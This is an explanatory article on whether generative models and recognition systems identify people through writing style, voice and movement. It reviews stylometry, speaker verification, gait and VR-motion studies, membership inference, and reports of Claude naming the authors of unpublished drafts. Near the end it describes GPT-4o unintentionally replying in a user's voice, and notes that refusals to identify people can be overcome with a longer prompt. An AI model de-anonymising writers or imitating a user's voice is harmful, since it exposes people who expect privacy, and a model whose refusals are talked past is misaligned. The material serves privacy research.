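# Can generative models reveal who someone is through style rather than content?

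## What it means to leak identity through style

A text, a recording or a video can identify the person behind it even when nothing in it names them. In June 1696 the mathematician Johann Bernoulli challenged his colleagues to find the curve along which a bead, sliding without friction, gets from one point to a lower one in the shortest time. Isaac Newton solved it in a night and published his answer anonymously in the Royal Society's journal. The answer contained no personal facts and didn't show his method. Bernoulli told a correspondent that he recognised the author all the same, as one knows a lion by its claw.

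Scholars have since turned this kind of recognition into a technique. Stylometry measures features of writing to work out who wrote a text, and behavioural biometrics does the same with gait, gesture, typing and speech. Both are used for re-identification, linking an unnamed sample to a known person. Generative models, which produce text, speech, images and video, raise the issue again because they learn from enormous collections of what people have written, said and done on camera. If a model retains one person's habits from training, it might be able to recognise or imitate that person, even if it was built for other purposes.

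### Content and style

Content is the facts, topic, action or scene in a text, recording or video. Style is whatever stays recognisable in how a particular person writes, speaks or moves when the content changes. Someone who writes only about beekeeping is easy to tell apart from people who never do, but this difference in topic reveals nothing about their style.

Wang's (2023) survey, *Authorship identification under domain shift*, repeats an old example of a writer reporting one fact in several ways, including "We were at a loss to find a suitable attendant for her" and "Finding her a satisfactory attendant had us in a predicament". A writer who keeps preferring one construction to the other, whatever the subject, has a style. Much of that style lies in small grammatical words. When Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace tried in the 1960s to determine who wrote the disputed *Federalist*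 papers, they counted words like "upon" and avoided words like "war". The pseudonymous blogger dynomight explains in *Pseudpocalypse* that people write "war" when they are discussing war, whereas their use of "upon" depends mostly on how much they like the word.

In speech, style includes rhythm, accent and timbre, the sound quality that distinguishes voices at the same pitch and loudness. For movement, *Person Identification from Contextual Motion* (Kviatkovsky, Rivlin and Shimshoni, 2026) describes a scheme that other researchers have applied to walking. It treats the repeating cycle of the walk as content and one person's variations on it as style.

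Style and content cannot always be separated. People return to the same subjects, so a favourite topic is both content and habit. A program that learns to judge whether two texts share an author can do well by noticing that both concern fishing, a problem that Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen (2022), in *Same Author or Just Same Topic?*, set out to control. Topic also affects features that look purely formal. Wang gives the example of a writer whose available texts are all about theatre. The letter pair "th" appears too often in that writer's profile, so a classifier will lean towards other texts about theatre, or about theory. Scholars also disagree about whether some features are style or content. Wang counts habits of arrangement as style, whereas Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, group a text's organisation with its ideas, which they separate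 from its prose to ask whether a person or a machine supplied each.

Accounts also differ on what a recognisable style is. On one account, every speaker has their own version of the language, called an idiolect. The linguist Jack Grieve, whose argument Wang reports, thinks stylometry mostly detects small differences in register, the variety of language that suits a situation. Two columnists on the same newspaper may be distinguishable because one tells stories and the other prefers to explain. If stylometry detects only such differences, a columnist's style may not carry over to their text messages.

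It may not be possible to separate style cleanly from content. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (2023) acknowledges this and adds that content is sometimes a good clue to authorship. Newton's case probably involved both, since his solution contained little prose and Bernoulli may have recognised the mathematics as much as the style. The difference still matters to someone who wants to stay anonymous, because habits of phrasing are harder to notice and change than subject matter.

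### How the models learn

A generative model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. In pre-training, developers run the model over billions or trillions of examples and adjust the weights when it makes mistakes. They may then fine-tune it, or train it further, on a narrower collection, such as one company's recordings.

A text model is trained on one task, which is to assign a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. Training is meant to reduce a penalty, which Aboulalaâ (2026) writes out in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the training text.

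That penalty applies to style as well as content, so a model can lower it by predicting a writer's habits. Suppose writers in general choose "upon" over "on" one time in ten, and one columnist chooses it half the time. If a model always gives "upon" a probability of 0.1, its penalty on this columnist's articles averages about 1.7 bits per choice (a bit is the unit when the logarithm has base 2). If the byline or the style of the opening paragraphs lets the model raise the probability to 0.5, the penalty falls to 1 bit. These reductions add up over thousands of articles, so ordinary training rewards a model for tying habits to names, even if nobody intends it.

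Most image generators learn differently. During training, random noise is added to a picture and a network learns to predict that noise. The network can then start from pure noise and remove it a little at a time until a new picture appears. Aboulalaâ gives the example of a model that learns from 500 cat pictures to draw a cat that never existed. If the model also receives a caption at every step, it can learn to draw what the words describe. Current video generators mostly apply the same method to compressed video, so they have to model how things move as well as how they look. Some speech systems produce sound token by token, and others use a process similar to noise removal.

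Developers want a model trained on data about 500 cats to learn about cats in general. A model memorises when it also retains something specific to particular training data, such as one of those cats. Style can fall between general patterns and memorisation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a model that trains on enough nineteenth-century Romantic English poetry to recognise new poems in that style and write more of them. A whole movement shared that style, but a model might learn one person's style in the same way.

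### Stored in the weights or supplied with the request

When a system imitates someone, the identity can come from a sample it is given or from its weights, and the result may sound the same. Modern speech synthesisers take in the text to speak and a short reference recording of the voice to speak it in. *Hearing the Whispers* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) writes the output as a function of the text, the reference recording and the weights. In cloning from a sample, the identity comes from the recording, so the model needs to capture well how voices differ in general but doesn't need to have memorised this particular voice. *Voice Cloning* (2025), a survey, notes that such systems need a special component, such as a speaker encoder, which turns the recording into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that similar samples get similar numbers. Two recordings of one person should therefore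 have closer embeddings than recordings of two different people.

Fine-tuning on a person's recordings changes the model's weights, so traces of the speaker remain there even when no recording accompanies the request. Some products fall between fine-tuning and cloning from a recording. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes both cloning from a recording and a "professional" clone, which optimises one speaker embedding and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The professional clone stores the speaker's identity in a single vector beside the main model, and an operator could presumably delete that vector.

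Where the identity is stored limits which remedies can work. Lee, Shin and Lee (2026), in *Erasing Your Voice Before It's Heard*, point out that unlearning by retraining covers only speakers in the training set, while the same kind of model can imitate the voices of people it never trained on.

*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) requires a matched comparison before a model is credited with memory. If a prompt supplies a sentence and asks the model to repeat it, a capable model will do so equally well whether the sentence comes from its training data or was written that morning, so success shows only that the model can copy. The tester must therefore run the same procedure on comparable material from outside the training data, and credit the model with memory only where its score is too high for such material to explain. The same reasoning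 applies when a model convincingly imitates a singer from a ten-second clip. The imitation becomes evidence of a stored identity if the model does better for that singer than for similar singers whose recordings were not used in training.

### Four routes by which identity gets out

A model may leak identity by naming the writer of a new, unsigned text that someone pastes in. Desai and colleagues set this task with one text and no web search, list of suspects or samples of anyone's writing, so any correct name has to come from what is stored in the model's weights. A model that has a search engine or a folder of candidates' writings can instead match the text to a person, even one who never appeared in its training data.

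A model may also imitate the manner of a person whose data it trained on. A user can ask for this by name, but it could also happen unasked, as when a prompt calls for a man crossing a street and the video shows some real person's walk. A video made from words alone has no reference footage, so a recognisable walk must have come from the model's weights unless the resemblance is chance. The extreme case is an extraction attack, in which someone gets a model to output training data or a near copy of it. Cooper and colleagues treat extraction as narrower than memorisation, since a model can encode a passage that no prompt reliably brings out. Their definitions concern particular sequences of text, however, and a manner of writing or walking is not a sequence. An imitation may be unmistakable and still match no single item in the training data, so a researcher cannot detect it just by searching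 for copied words and needs some recogniser, human or automatic, to judge whose manner it is.

Membership inference tests whether a given record, or any data from a given person, was used in training. The tester must already have a person in mind, so the test doesn't identify an unknown person. Cai and colleagues describe two versions for speech. A public figure who suspects that a company trained on their voice can run the test with any recordings of themselves, without knowing which ones the company used. Someone who has a particular recording, perhaps a leaked voice message, can test whether that file was in the training set. In both versions, the tester queries the model, scores how closely its output matches the real recording, and answers yes if the score is above a threshold. To test a single recording, for example, the tester can give the model the recording and its transcript and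 have it speak the words again. The test relies on models reproducing their training data more faithfully than other data. A yes can be serious by itself if the training set consisted of medical consultations.

A model can also carry a person's identity from an input video into its output. *Video Generation Models* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes video-to-video editing as changing a source clip to fit an instruction while preserving its layout in space and time, including how objects move. Software can therefore give an actor a new face and body but keep their walk. Kviatkovsky and colleagues recommend recording people as moving skeletons because this hides their appearance, but they also recommend using these recordings to tell people apart. Since the model's weights need not contain anything about the actor, this kind of leak is not prevented by differential privacy, a mathematical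 limit on how much one unit of training data can change a model.

### What a success rate means

The usual measure for naming is top-1 accuracy, the share of samples for which the first guess is the right person. Yes-or-no tests such as membership inference usually use AUC ("area under the curve"), which measures how well a score separates two groups. It equals the chance that a random member of the group that should score higher outscores a random member of the other. Suppose a test gives scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 to three speakers from the training set, and 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2 to three speakers from outside it. The training-set speaker scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.0.

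Top-1 accuracy means little without the size of the candidate pool. An accuracy of 50% is 20 times the rate of blind guessing among 40 people (2.5%), but 25,000 times the rate among 50,000 people (0.002%).

Identifying an author gets much harder as the number of candidates grows. Suppose each wrong candidate has the same small, independent chance of matching the sample better than the true author does. To pick the right person half the time, a recogniser must keep that chance to about 1 in 57 with 39 wrong candidates, and to about 1 in 72,000 with 49,999. Under these assumptions, a recogniser that is right 50% of the time among 40 people would be right less than once in a thousand tries among 400, even though its AUC of 0.98 looks close to perfect. Accuracy should fall more slowly for real recognisers, because some samples are distinctive enough to be identified among any number of candidates.

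The same arithmetic is more worrying for anyone who writes under a pseudonym. Dynomight estimates that identifying one person among N takes about log₂ N bits of information. A group of 40 people requires between 5 and 6 bits, 50,000 people between 15 and 16, and the 490 million people dynomight counts in the English-speaking world about 29. Doubling the pool adds only one bit. Ten quirks rarely supply ten bits because writing habits overlap, but a longer text reveals more quirks.

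Pools can also be closed, meaning the true author is certain to be on the list, or open. Wang observes that the closed-pool assumption often fails for historical, forensic and web-scale questions, where the right answer may be "none of these". When a model names an author from the text alone, the pool is everyone whose name it could produce, and there is no simple chance level. The subject of the text may shrink that pool drastically before style plays any part. For example, only five people submitted solutions to Bernoulli's contest.

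## How well people can be recognised by how they write, speak and move

In recognition studies, researchers collect samples from people whose identity they know, train a program on some of the samples and test how well it identifies who produced the rest. These studies don't involve generative models, but the results are still relevant to such models. A generative model can reveal who someone is only through habits that distinguish that person from others, and a purpose-built recogniser is the most direct test of whether a habit is distinctive.

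### Writing

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 85 essays under the name "Publius" in support of the proposed US Constitution. Hamilton and Madison later both claimed to have written the same twelve. Mosteller and Wallace began by measuring each man's writing habits in the essays whose author was certain. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, and Madison about once per five thousand.

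Suppose a disputed essay of 2,000 words doesn't contain "upon". At Hamilton's rate the word should turn up six times, and if each use is independent, the chance of seeing none is e⁻⁶, or about 0.0025. At Madison's rate the expected count is 0.4 and the chance is e⁻⁰·⁴, or about 0.67. The missing word therefore favours Madison by about 270 to 1. Real writers use words in clumps, which weakens the evidence, and Mosteller and Wallace allowed for this. They combined about thirty such words and found Madison the more likely author of all twelve essays.

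Later stylometry uses more features in the same way. Patel, Narayan and Patel, whose study comes next, compute ten for each text: average word length, average sentence length, vocabulary richness, and the shares of punctuation, common function words, nouns, verbs, adjectives, capital letters and digits. Vocabulary richness is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, so "to be or not to be" scores 4/6. Such features can depend on things other than style. Richness, for example, falls as a text gets longer because words recur. Another standard method counts short runs of characters, which pick up word endings, spelling and punctuation without any grammatical analysis. With either method, each text becomes a list of numbers. A program then either learns to sort the lists by author, or averages each author's lists into a profile and matches a new text to the nearest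 profile.

Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026), in *PromptPrint*, studied whether people can be recognised by how they write short instructions to chatbots. They used WildChat-1M, a public collection of over a million real ChatGPT conversations that labels users by scrambled internet addresses. They kept only the first message of each conversation, because people tend to pick up the chatbot's vocabulary as a conversation goes on. This left 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 users, and half of the prompts were under about 100 characters long. In each of five rounds, they trained on 16 prompts and tested on two from each of about 828 candidate users, so a blind guess would be right about 0.12% of the time.

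Their word-counting system, which gives more weight to words and word pairs that few prompts contain, named the right user for 63.0% of the test prompts. A system that used embeddings of meaning, which put differently worded requests for the same thing close together, reached 52.4%, and a blend of the two reached 64.2%. The ten stylometric features alone reached 24.9%.

Word counts identified users better than meaning did, which Patel and colleagues take as evidence that identity lies in wording rather than intent. However, word counts also reflect topic, which the study doesn't control for. A system designed to ignore phrasing still attributed half of the prompts correctly, so many of these users must be recognisable from what they ask for. The ten stylometric features depend less on topic, so their score of 24.9%, about 200 times the chance rate, is better evidence that people can be recognised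 by style. Even these features vary with the task, since requests for code tend to be short and full of digits.

The researchers also tried to disguise the prompts. Swapping up to 30% of adjectives and adverbs for synonyms made almost no difference to accuracy, but having another model paraphrase each prompt completely lowered it from 64.2% to 42.9%. That is still about 350 times the chance rate, although Patel and colleagues conclude that the fingerprint disappears when the wording is replaced. Because a paraphrase keeps the meaning, the remaining accuracy probably came mostly from subject matter, and the 21-point drop is a rough estimate of what phrasing contributed.

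The labels are internet addresses, which adds some uncertainty because several people may share one address and one person may use several. Patel and colleagues argue that this makes the task harder, so their figures understate the true accuracy. But the labels might also make the task easier. If someone's address changes often, 20 prompts from one address probably date from a short period when that person was working on the same things.

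Accuracy fell fairly slowly as the number of candidates grew. Word counts identified 76.9% of users in a group of 100 and 62.3% in the full group of 1,034. If every wrong candidate had the same independent chance of beating the true author, accuracy in the full group would have been about 6%. With only five known prompts per person, accuracy in the full group fell to 38.7%.

### Voice

Speaker verification is the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person, regardless of what is said. In *ReDimNet2+*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) trained a system on about 8,675 hours of speech from 63,934 people. During training, the network turns each clip into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and must identify the speaker from it. The training penalty includes a margin, so a clip must match its own speaker clearly, not just barely. This pulls the embeddings of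 one person's clips together and pushes those of different people apart. The researchers also distorted about half of the clips with noise, echo, filters, or phone or music-file compression, so that the network would learn to ignore the recording equipment.

The trained network can then compare voices that were not in its training data. It turns two recordings into embeddings, scales each to length 1, multiplies them number by number and adds up the products. The result, the cosine similarity, is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are unrelated. With embeddings of only two numbers, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) score 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96, whereas (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) score 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Real embeddings have a hundred numbers or more. If the score is above a threshold, the system treats the recordings as coming from the same speaker.

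A low threshold lets strangers through, and a high one rejects genuine speakers. Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where both mistakes are equally common. The standard test uses VoxCeleb1, which *Speaker Verification with Speech-Aware LLMs* (2026) describes as over 100,000 clips from YouTube videos of 1,251 celebrities. On its original list of test pairs, a statistical method from before the deep-learning era had an equal error rate of 8.8%, and a later neural network, ECAPA-TDNN, had 0.8%. Borodin and colleagues report 0.35%, using only four seconds of each recording. Their system's error rate was 1.06% on a harder list, in which the strangers are more alike, and 1.99% on a test that put recordings through 26 kinds of distortion.

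These low rates depend on the test material. *Revisiting Label-Free Speaker Embedding Enhancement with vMF Profile Likelihood* (2026) reports an error of 0.91% for an ECAPA model on VoxCeleb1 and 18.28% for the same model on CN-Celeb, a collection of Chinese web recordings. Some of the gap may come from people changing how they use their voices, since CN-Celeb covers many genres and a person may be chatting in one clip and singing or acting in another. But the language and recording conditions also differ, and these figures don't show how much each factor contributes.

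Verifying a claimed identity is also much easier than finding someone in a crowd. At an error rate of 0.35%, a search through 50,000 strangers would produce about 175 false matches for one recording. An operator could raise the threshold to reduce these, but would miss more true matches. Even a perfect match wouldn't reveal how much the speaker's habits contributed, because the embedding combines timbre, which depends partly on the size and shape of the throat and mouth, with rhythm and accent, which are largely learned.

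### Movement

In 1977 the psychologists James Cutting and Lynn Kozlowski showed people only a few moving points attached to a walker's body. Viewers picked out their friends from a group of six 38% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. Computers have since identified people by their movement in far larger groups.

Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users from Head & Hand Motion*, used recordings of 55,541 people playing Beat Saber, a virtual reality game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. The largest earlier study of this kind had 511 participants. All the measurements came from a headset and two hand controllers. For the second before and the second after each cut, the researchers summarised the position and rotation of the head and each hand by the minimum, maximum, mean, median and standard deviation. This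 gives 105 numbers for each of the two seconds, and another 22 describe the block and the cut, for a total of 232. Including the block lets the program compare how different people respond to the same thing.

The program trained on five minutes of play per person, and the test recordings came from other sessions, nearly always on other days. Given a single two-second sample, it picked the right player from the whole list 48% of the time. Accuracy rose to 73% with 10 seconds of movement, 93% with a minute and 94% with 100 seconds.

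Height and reach explain only part of how the program recognises players. The eight most useful features mainly reflect these two traits, and Nair and colleagues estimate that together they supply about 12 bits of information, enough to tell apart roughly 4,000 people but not 55,541. They attribute 22.9% of the information the program used to fixed body measurements, 73.9% to movement, and the rest to the details of the block. The program recognised players with at least 100 recorded games more than 99.5% of the time, and those with five or fewer much less often. Nair and colleagues think that regular players settle into movements that they repeat almost exactly.

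These results all come from one game, and people may be harder to recognise in other games or in virtual meetings. Differences between headsets might also have helped the program identify people, since some track movement more precisely than others. The researchers kept the device model out of the program's inputs, but the recordings could still contain traces of it.

#### Free throws

A program can recognise someone in a video by their face or clothes rather than by how they move. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (Lei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces BALLER120, a dataset for testing which of these cues a program uses. It contains 4,583 clips, averaging 1.7 seconds, of 120 professional basketball players taking free throws. The players all perform the same routine at a similar level of skill, so the action itself does little to identify them.

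The researchers prepared three versions of each clip. One shows the player's full appearance without the background, one shows only the player's silhouette, and one shows only a moving skeleton of the player's joints. They rescaled all the clips to a common size, which hides a player's height. They took three video networks that other researchers had trained to recognise actions, and retrained a separate copy of each network on each version to recognise players.

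In one test, the researchers split each player's clips at random, so the same jerseys could appear in training and testing. In another, every test clip showed the player in a jersey the network had not seen him wear. The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, and random guessing would score 0.8. For skeletons, the researchers ran the new-jersey test only on the network that performed best with them.

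| Network | Version of the clip | Same jerseys possible | New jerseys only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MViTv2 | Full appearance | 98.6 | 5.3 |
| MViTv2 | Silhouette | 98.4 | 89.1 |
| MViTv2 | Skeleton | 97.8 | 94.0 |
| VideoMAEV2 | Full appearance | 98.0 | 1.3 |
| VideoMAEV2 | Silhouette | 95.5 | 84.4 |
| VideoMAEV2 | Skeleton | 25.1 | – |
| UniFormerV2 | Full appearance | 97.5 | 22.9 |
| UniFormerV2 | Silhouette | 95.7 | 88.8 |
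| UniFormerV2 | Skeleton | 87.9 | – |

The networks given the full video did very badly when people changed jerseys, even though their clips contained all the movement that the silhouettes did. They had learned to rely on clothing because it was the easier clue. High accuracy on ordinary video is therefore weak evidence that a network recognises people by how they move.

The networks trained on full appearance did better in a retrieval test, in which a network searches a set of clips for the one most similar to a given clip. Even with new jerseys, they put a clip of the right player first 85% to 90% of the time. They may have done this by recognising the clothes rather than anything else about the players, because all the clips came from the test portion and a player could be wearing the same new jersey in two of them.

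A silhouette shows a player's build as well as his shooting technique, so networks may be recognising players partly by build. Lei and colleagues blurred the edges of the silhouettes, which lowered accuracy by 0.9 to 3.4 points, and concluded that the networks rely on how the shot unfolds rather than on fixed shape. But blurring leaves proportions intact, such as the length of the legs relative to the trunk. An image network given only the first silhouette of each clip still named the right player 77% of the time. Given all the frames as separate pictures, it reached 90%, compared with 95% to 98% for the video networks that saw them in order. Much of what identifies a player must therefore be his build and the way he stands before shooting, and the movement adds to that.

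#### Everyday actions

In free throws and Beat Saber, the action stays the same. A program that recognises people at home or in the street has to cope with their doing different things, so it helps to separate style from content. Kviatkovsky and colleagues describe a way to do this for walking. It comes from Joshua Tenenbaum and William Freeman, who modelled an observation as a mixture of two sets of numbers multiplied together, one for content and one for style.

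As a simplified example, suppose that a standard stride swings the arm 20 degrees forward at one moment and 10 degrees back at another. Those angles are the content, and a walker's style is a number that multiplies them. A walker with a multiplier of 1.5 swings the arm 30 degrees forward and 15 back, and a walker with a multiplier of 0.8 swings it 16 forward and 8 back. Real models use many such numbers at once. Because the style is separate, it can be combined with content from elsewhere. Researchers first used the method on human movement mainly to animate people making movements they had not been recorded making.

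Kviatkovsky and colleagues work out which action a person is performing and compare it only with each candidate's earlier performances of that action, without extracting a separate style. Each candidate's score is their starting probability multiplied by the probability of the recorded movement given that candidate and action. The program estimates the second probability from the distance between the new movement and the candidate's most similar earlier one. For several movements, it multiplies the probabilities together.

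This method works better with a variety of actions. Suppose Anna raises her arms much as Ben does but ducks differently, while Carla ducks like Ben but raises her arms differently. The program may confuse Ben with Carla however many times he ducks, but it will tell him apart from both women if he ducks once and raises his arms once. Consistent with this, Kviatkovsky and colleagues found that a set of different actions identified people better than the same number of repetitions of one action.

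The researchers used skeletons from depth cameras to identify people from a single performance. Among 29 people making 12 distinctive gestures, such as throwing or bowing, the method was right 98% of the time when the action was known and 95% when it had to be inferred. Among only nine people doing simple things such as sitting down or clapping, with one earlier example of each action, the figures were 58% and 57%. The largest collection they used has 40 people performing 60 everyday actions. There the method reached 51% with the action known and 41% without, while a neural network trained with only the people's identities as labels reached 68%. To find out whether skeletons needed anonymising, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2021) tested three networks on the same collection in *Anonymization for Skeleton Action Recognition*, and these averaged 80%.

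Both teams tested on camera angles they had not used in training. But the cameras in that collection filmed each performance at the same time, so the training data included the same performances from other angles. A program that had to recognise these people on another occasion would probably do worse.

### Body shape, later days and strangers

Skeleton recordings of movement preserve body proportions, which can be enough to identify someone in a small group. Kviatkovsky and colleagues point out that height alone would identify people in their datasets fairly well, but would help less with ten times as many people. For some experiments they therefore stretched or shrank every limb to a standard length. In a game in which 22 players intercepted flying asteroids with any limb, a program that chose each asteroid to reveal as much as possible about the player's identity still reached 90% confidence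 in the right player after an average of seven asteroids.

In *Understanding Person Identification Through Gait*, Hanisch, Muschter and colleagues (2022) tried to separate body shape from habits of movement in precise recordings of 57 people walking. With the full recordings, their program recognised almost everybody. When they replaced each stride with its average pose, which removes all movement, accuracy was still 91%. When they instead kept only the changes from one pose to the next, accuracy didn't fall. Body shape and movement are each nearly enough to tell 57 people apart, so these results don't show how much a recogniser relies on either when it has both. The separation is also incomplete, because people with longer legs cover more distance between poses, so the movement data still contain information about body shape. The legs alone were enough to identify people perfectly, but accuracy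 was still 97% when they were removed from the data.

Gait recognition in public places mixes movement with appearance even more. It usually works from silhouettes in ordinary footage, and *MHRGait* (2026) notes that silhouettes change with clothing and body proportions as well as walking. Methods that rely on skeletons or body models often do worse on such footage. *DPAGait* (2026) attributes this mainly to missing cues such as body shape. Gait recognition therefore identifies people partly by their build.

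People also become harder to recognise over time, since they don't move the same way every week. Miller, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of Duration and Delay on the Identifiability of VR Motion*, followed 183 students who met in virtual reality for about half an hour a week over eight weeks, mostly to hold discussions and build things. Their program received only the speed and acceleration of the head and hands. When it trained and tested on different parts of the same sessions, it identified 72% of the students from five minutes of movement, and all of them from five minutes in each of eight sessions. When it trained on the first six weeks and tested on the last two, it identified 49% from five minutes and 78% from two whole sessions.

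Recognition got worse as the gap between training and testing grew. In a further test, Miller and colleagues trained on one week and tested on another, and estimated that the AUC fell from 0.86 for adjacent weeks to 0.74 for weeks seven apart. Several short recordings from different sessions gave better results than longer recordings from fewer sessions, presumably because they capture more of the ways a person varies.

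Nair and colleagues reached 94% accuracy among 55,541 Beat Saber players from under two minutes of play, while Miller and colleagues reached 49% among 183 students from five minutes. The players were all responding to similar blocks, and the program could measure their height and reach, whereas the students were doing whatever the class required, and the program had only their speeds and accelerations. Accuracy in one activity is therefore a poor guide to accuracy in another, even when the equipment is much the same.

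Nearly all of these accuracies also come from closed pools, where the right person is always among the candidates. Deciding whether that person is there is harder. Lei and colleagues tested their networks on 40 players absent from training, and the networks given silhouettes or skeletons mostly still did better than those given everything. But the clips searched in that test also included the right player.

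Patel and colleagues come closer to the harder question. To test whether a system could tell if a writer was known to it, they compared the prompts of about 206 outsiders with the profiles of everyone on the list and kept each outsider's best match. Their word-counting system, which was right 63% of the time when every writer was on the list, had an AUC of 0.62 on this task. With a threshold that wrongly accepted 1% of the outsiders, it accepted only 17% of the prompts from people on the list. At 0.1%, it accepted 3%.

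## Reports from people using deployed systems

Commercial chatbots are not built to identify authors, but in April 2026 several writers reported that one had named them from unsigned drafts. The best-documented case is that of Kelsey Piper, a journalist who has written online throughout her adult life. When a new model comes out, she pastes in passages she has never published and asks who wrote them. According to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 was the first model to get them all right. Piper described her tests in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, which gives these answers from three chatbots:

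| Unpublished text | Claude Opus 4.7 | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of a political column, 125 words | Piper | Matt Yglesias | Scott Alexander |
| School progress report | Piper | Freddie deBoer | Duncan Sabien |
| Film review | Piper | Piper | Ursula Vernon |
| Fantasy novel, about 500 words | Piper | K.J. Parker | – |
| College application essay, 15 years old | Piper | Piper | – |

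Piper found the column the least surprising, since she has published a lot of political commentary and the genre narrows the set of likely authors. The progress report was about education, which she also writes about. But she had never published a film review, and a week earlier the previous version of Claude had attributed that review to someone else.

Piper took several steps to rule out that Claude was getting her name from her account. She had saved no personal details there, had switched off memory and was using incognito mode. A friend got the same result on his own computer. She also got it through the API, which lets software send requests directly to a model. The API check is the strongest because such a request normally contains only what the sender puts in it.

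When Piper gave Claude passages by friends who have published little under their real names, it failed to identify the writers, but some of its wrong answers were people the writers knew. When she pasted in a close friend's messages from a private chat channel, Claude named two other members of the channel, one of them Piper herself. Given further passages, it named other mutual friends. Piper thinks that friends pick up one another's verbal habits, though they also share interests, and a model could use either to place someone in a social circle.

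### Other writers' attempts

Patrick Stevens, who considers himself a very minor internet personality, describes a similar test in *Claude knows who you are*. He cleared his custom instructions (standing notes that a user writes for the chatbot), changed his account name to "Unknown Visitor" and opened an incognito chat. He pasted in two paragraphs he had written that day about a Brazilian jiu-jitsu move and told Claude not to search the internet. Claude reliably gave his name, although he believes he had published at most a few passing comments on the sport.

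The topic could hardly have identified Stevens, so his case is better evidence of recognition by style than Piper's column is. However, his request began with a paragraph saying that Claude had often identified him from his published writing. This gave the model more of his prose and told it that the author had published work and liked to run experiments on chatbots. Stevens couldn't get the model to name him from that paragraph alone, but it may have helped. The model also named him at least 90% of the time one day but about 15% the next, and he never found out why.

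The columnist Megan McArdle tested Claude on her unpublished fiction, and Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* quotes her results. Claude identified her from 1,441 words of a romance novel she had begun almost 20 years earlier and from 1,132 words of a more recent science fiction novel. In one case, it identified her from 124 words of a eulogy for her mother, even though she had removed the most specific biographical details. These figures are the best results from repeated attempts with shorter and shorter passages, so they don't show how much text Claude usually needs. Each passage also needs a new conversation, because otherwise the model can repeat a name from earlier in the chat.

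By mid-2026 dynomight had a similar result with a newer model, Claude 4.8, and the first 1,000 words of a draft. The model linked the draft to a pseudonym, which doesn't reveal who is behind it.

### Other explanations for a right answer

Claude may have had information about the writer from outside the passage. One reader of The Argument repeated Piper's test and at first kept getting Scott Alexander and Matt Yglesias, even in incognito mode. The reader then realised that most of the wrong guesses were writers listed in their own account preferences. After they deleted the list, Claude named Piper every time. Account information can therefore affect the answer in incognito mode, but here it led Claude away from the right name. Nor can account information easily explain Piper's result through the API.

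A model might also fall back on a few prolific writers whenever a passage sounds like their part of the internet. The wrong guesses in Piper's table are nearly all well-known essayists or novelists, and a model that draws on a short list will sometimes be right by luck. Luck alone is unlikely to explain all five of Claude's correct answers, because the chance of picking Piper at random from 20 plausible writers five times in a row is about 1 in 3.2 million. But if Claude named Piper by default for this kind of prose, it would have been right all five times.

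Another reader suggested why the model might default to Piper. She had often asked chatbots to guess authors, and if accounts of those tests were in the training data, the model may have learned that the person asking is usually Piper. That could also explain why it named her as the author of her friend's messages, but not why it gave Stevens's and McArdle's own names when they tried it.

To rule out the possibility that Claude names Piper by default, a tester needs to know how often it gives her name for texts she didn't write. Suppose it names her for 90% of her own passages and for 5% of those by each of 19 similar writers. If all 20 writers submit 100 passages each, Claude will, on average, name her correctly 90 times and wrongly 95 times. An answer of "Kelsey Piper" would then be right only about 49% of the time, even though Piper would see it succeed on 90% of her own drafts.

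A model's explanation of how it recognised someone may be poor evidence of whether it relied on style or subject matter. Claude told Piper that effective altruists, members of a charitable movement with which she is associated, famously love the film she had reviewed, a claim she doubts. ChatGPT said the author of the college essay was clearly going to become an explainer of complicated policy, which is easy to conclude once one has Piper's name. A chatbot writes such an explanation after giving its answer, and the explanation can sound plausible without describing the computation that produced the name. Piper thinks that the models detect small habits of prose and then invent a chain of deductions to account for the result.

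### A chatbot speaking in its user's voice

The clearest report of a speech model imitating a user without being asked comes from a developer. In August 2024 OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card*, which describes the risks and safety tests of a model that could hold spoken conversations. It reports that in rare cases during testing, the model unintentionally replied in a voice like the user's. A press report saved on Readwise describes a recording in which the model shouts "No!" and finishes its sentence in a voice similar to the tester's.

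The imitation probably didn't depend on any memory of the tester from training. GPT-4o processes text and sound in a single network and builds its reply piece by piece from the conversation so far. OpenAI places a sample of the assistant's intended voice at the start of that conversation, but the conversation also contains the user's speech. If the model continues in the user's voice instead, it clones that voice from a sample the user supplied unintentionally.

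OpenAI trained the model to use the sample voice and allowed only preset voices, which it had made with actors. It also added a separate classifier that checks the output as the model produces it and stops the reply if the speaker doesn't match the chosen preset. In OpenAI's tests, this classifier caught every meaningful deviation, including clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt. About 4% of its alarms were false in English, and 5% in other languages. OpenAI acknowledged that the underlying weakness remained, and said only that the imitation was "rare", without giving a rate.

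The same system card covers a spoken version of Piper's test, in which a user asks the model who is speaking. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse unless the content gives the answer. The model may attribute a famous line from the Gettysburg Address to Lincoln, but it should not name a celebrity reading an ordinary sentence. Correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the released one. These figures measure the model's willingness to answer, not how many voices it could have recognised. Such refusals can also be easy to overcome. Claude was reluctant to identify a college applicant until Piper gave it a longer prompt.

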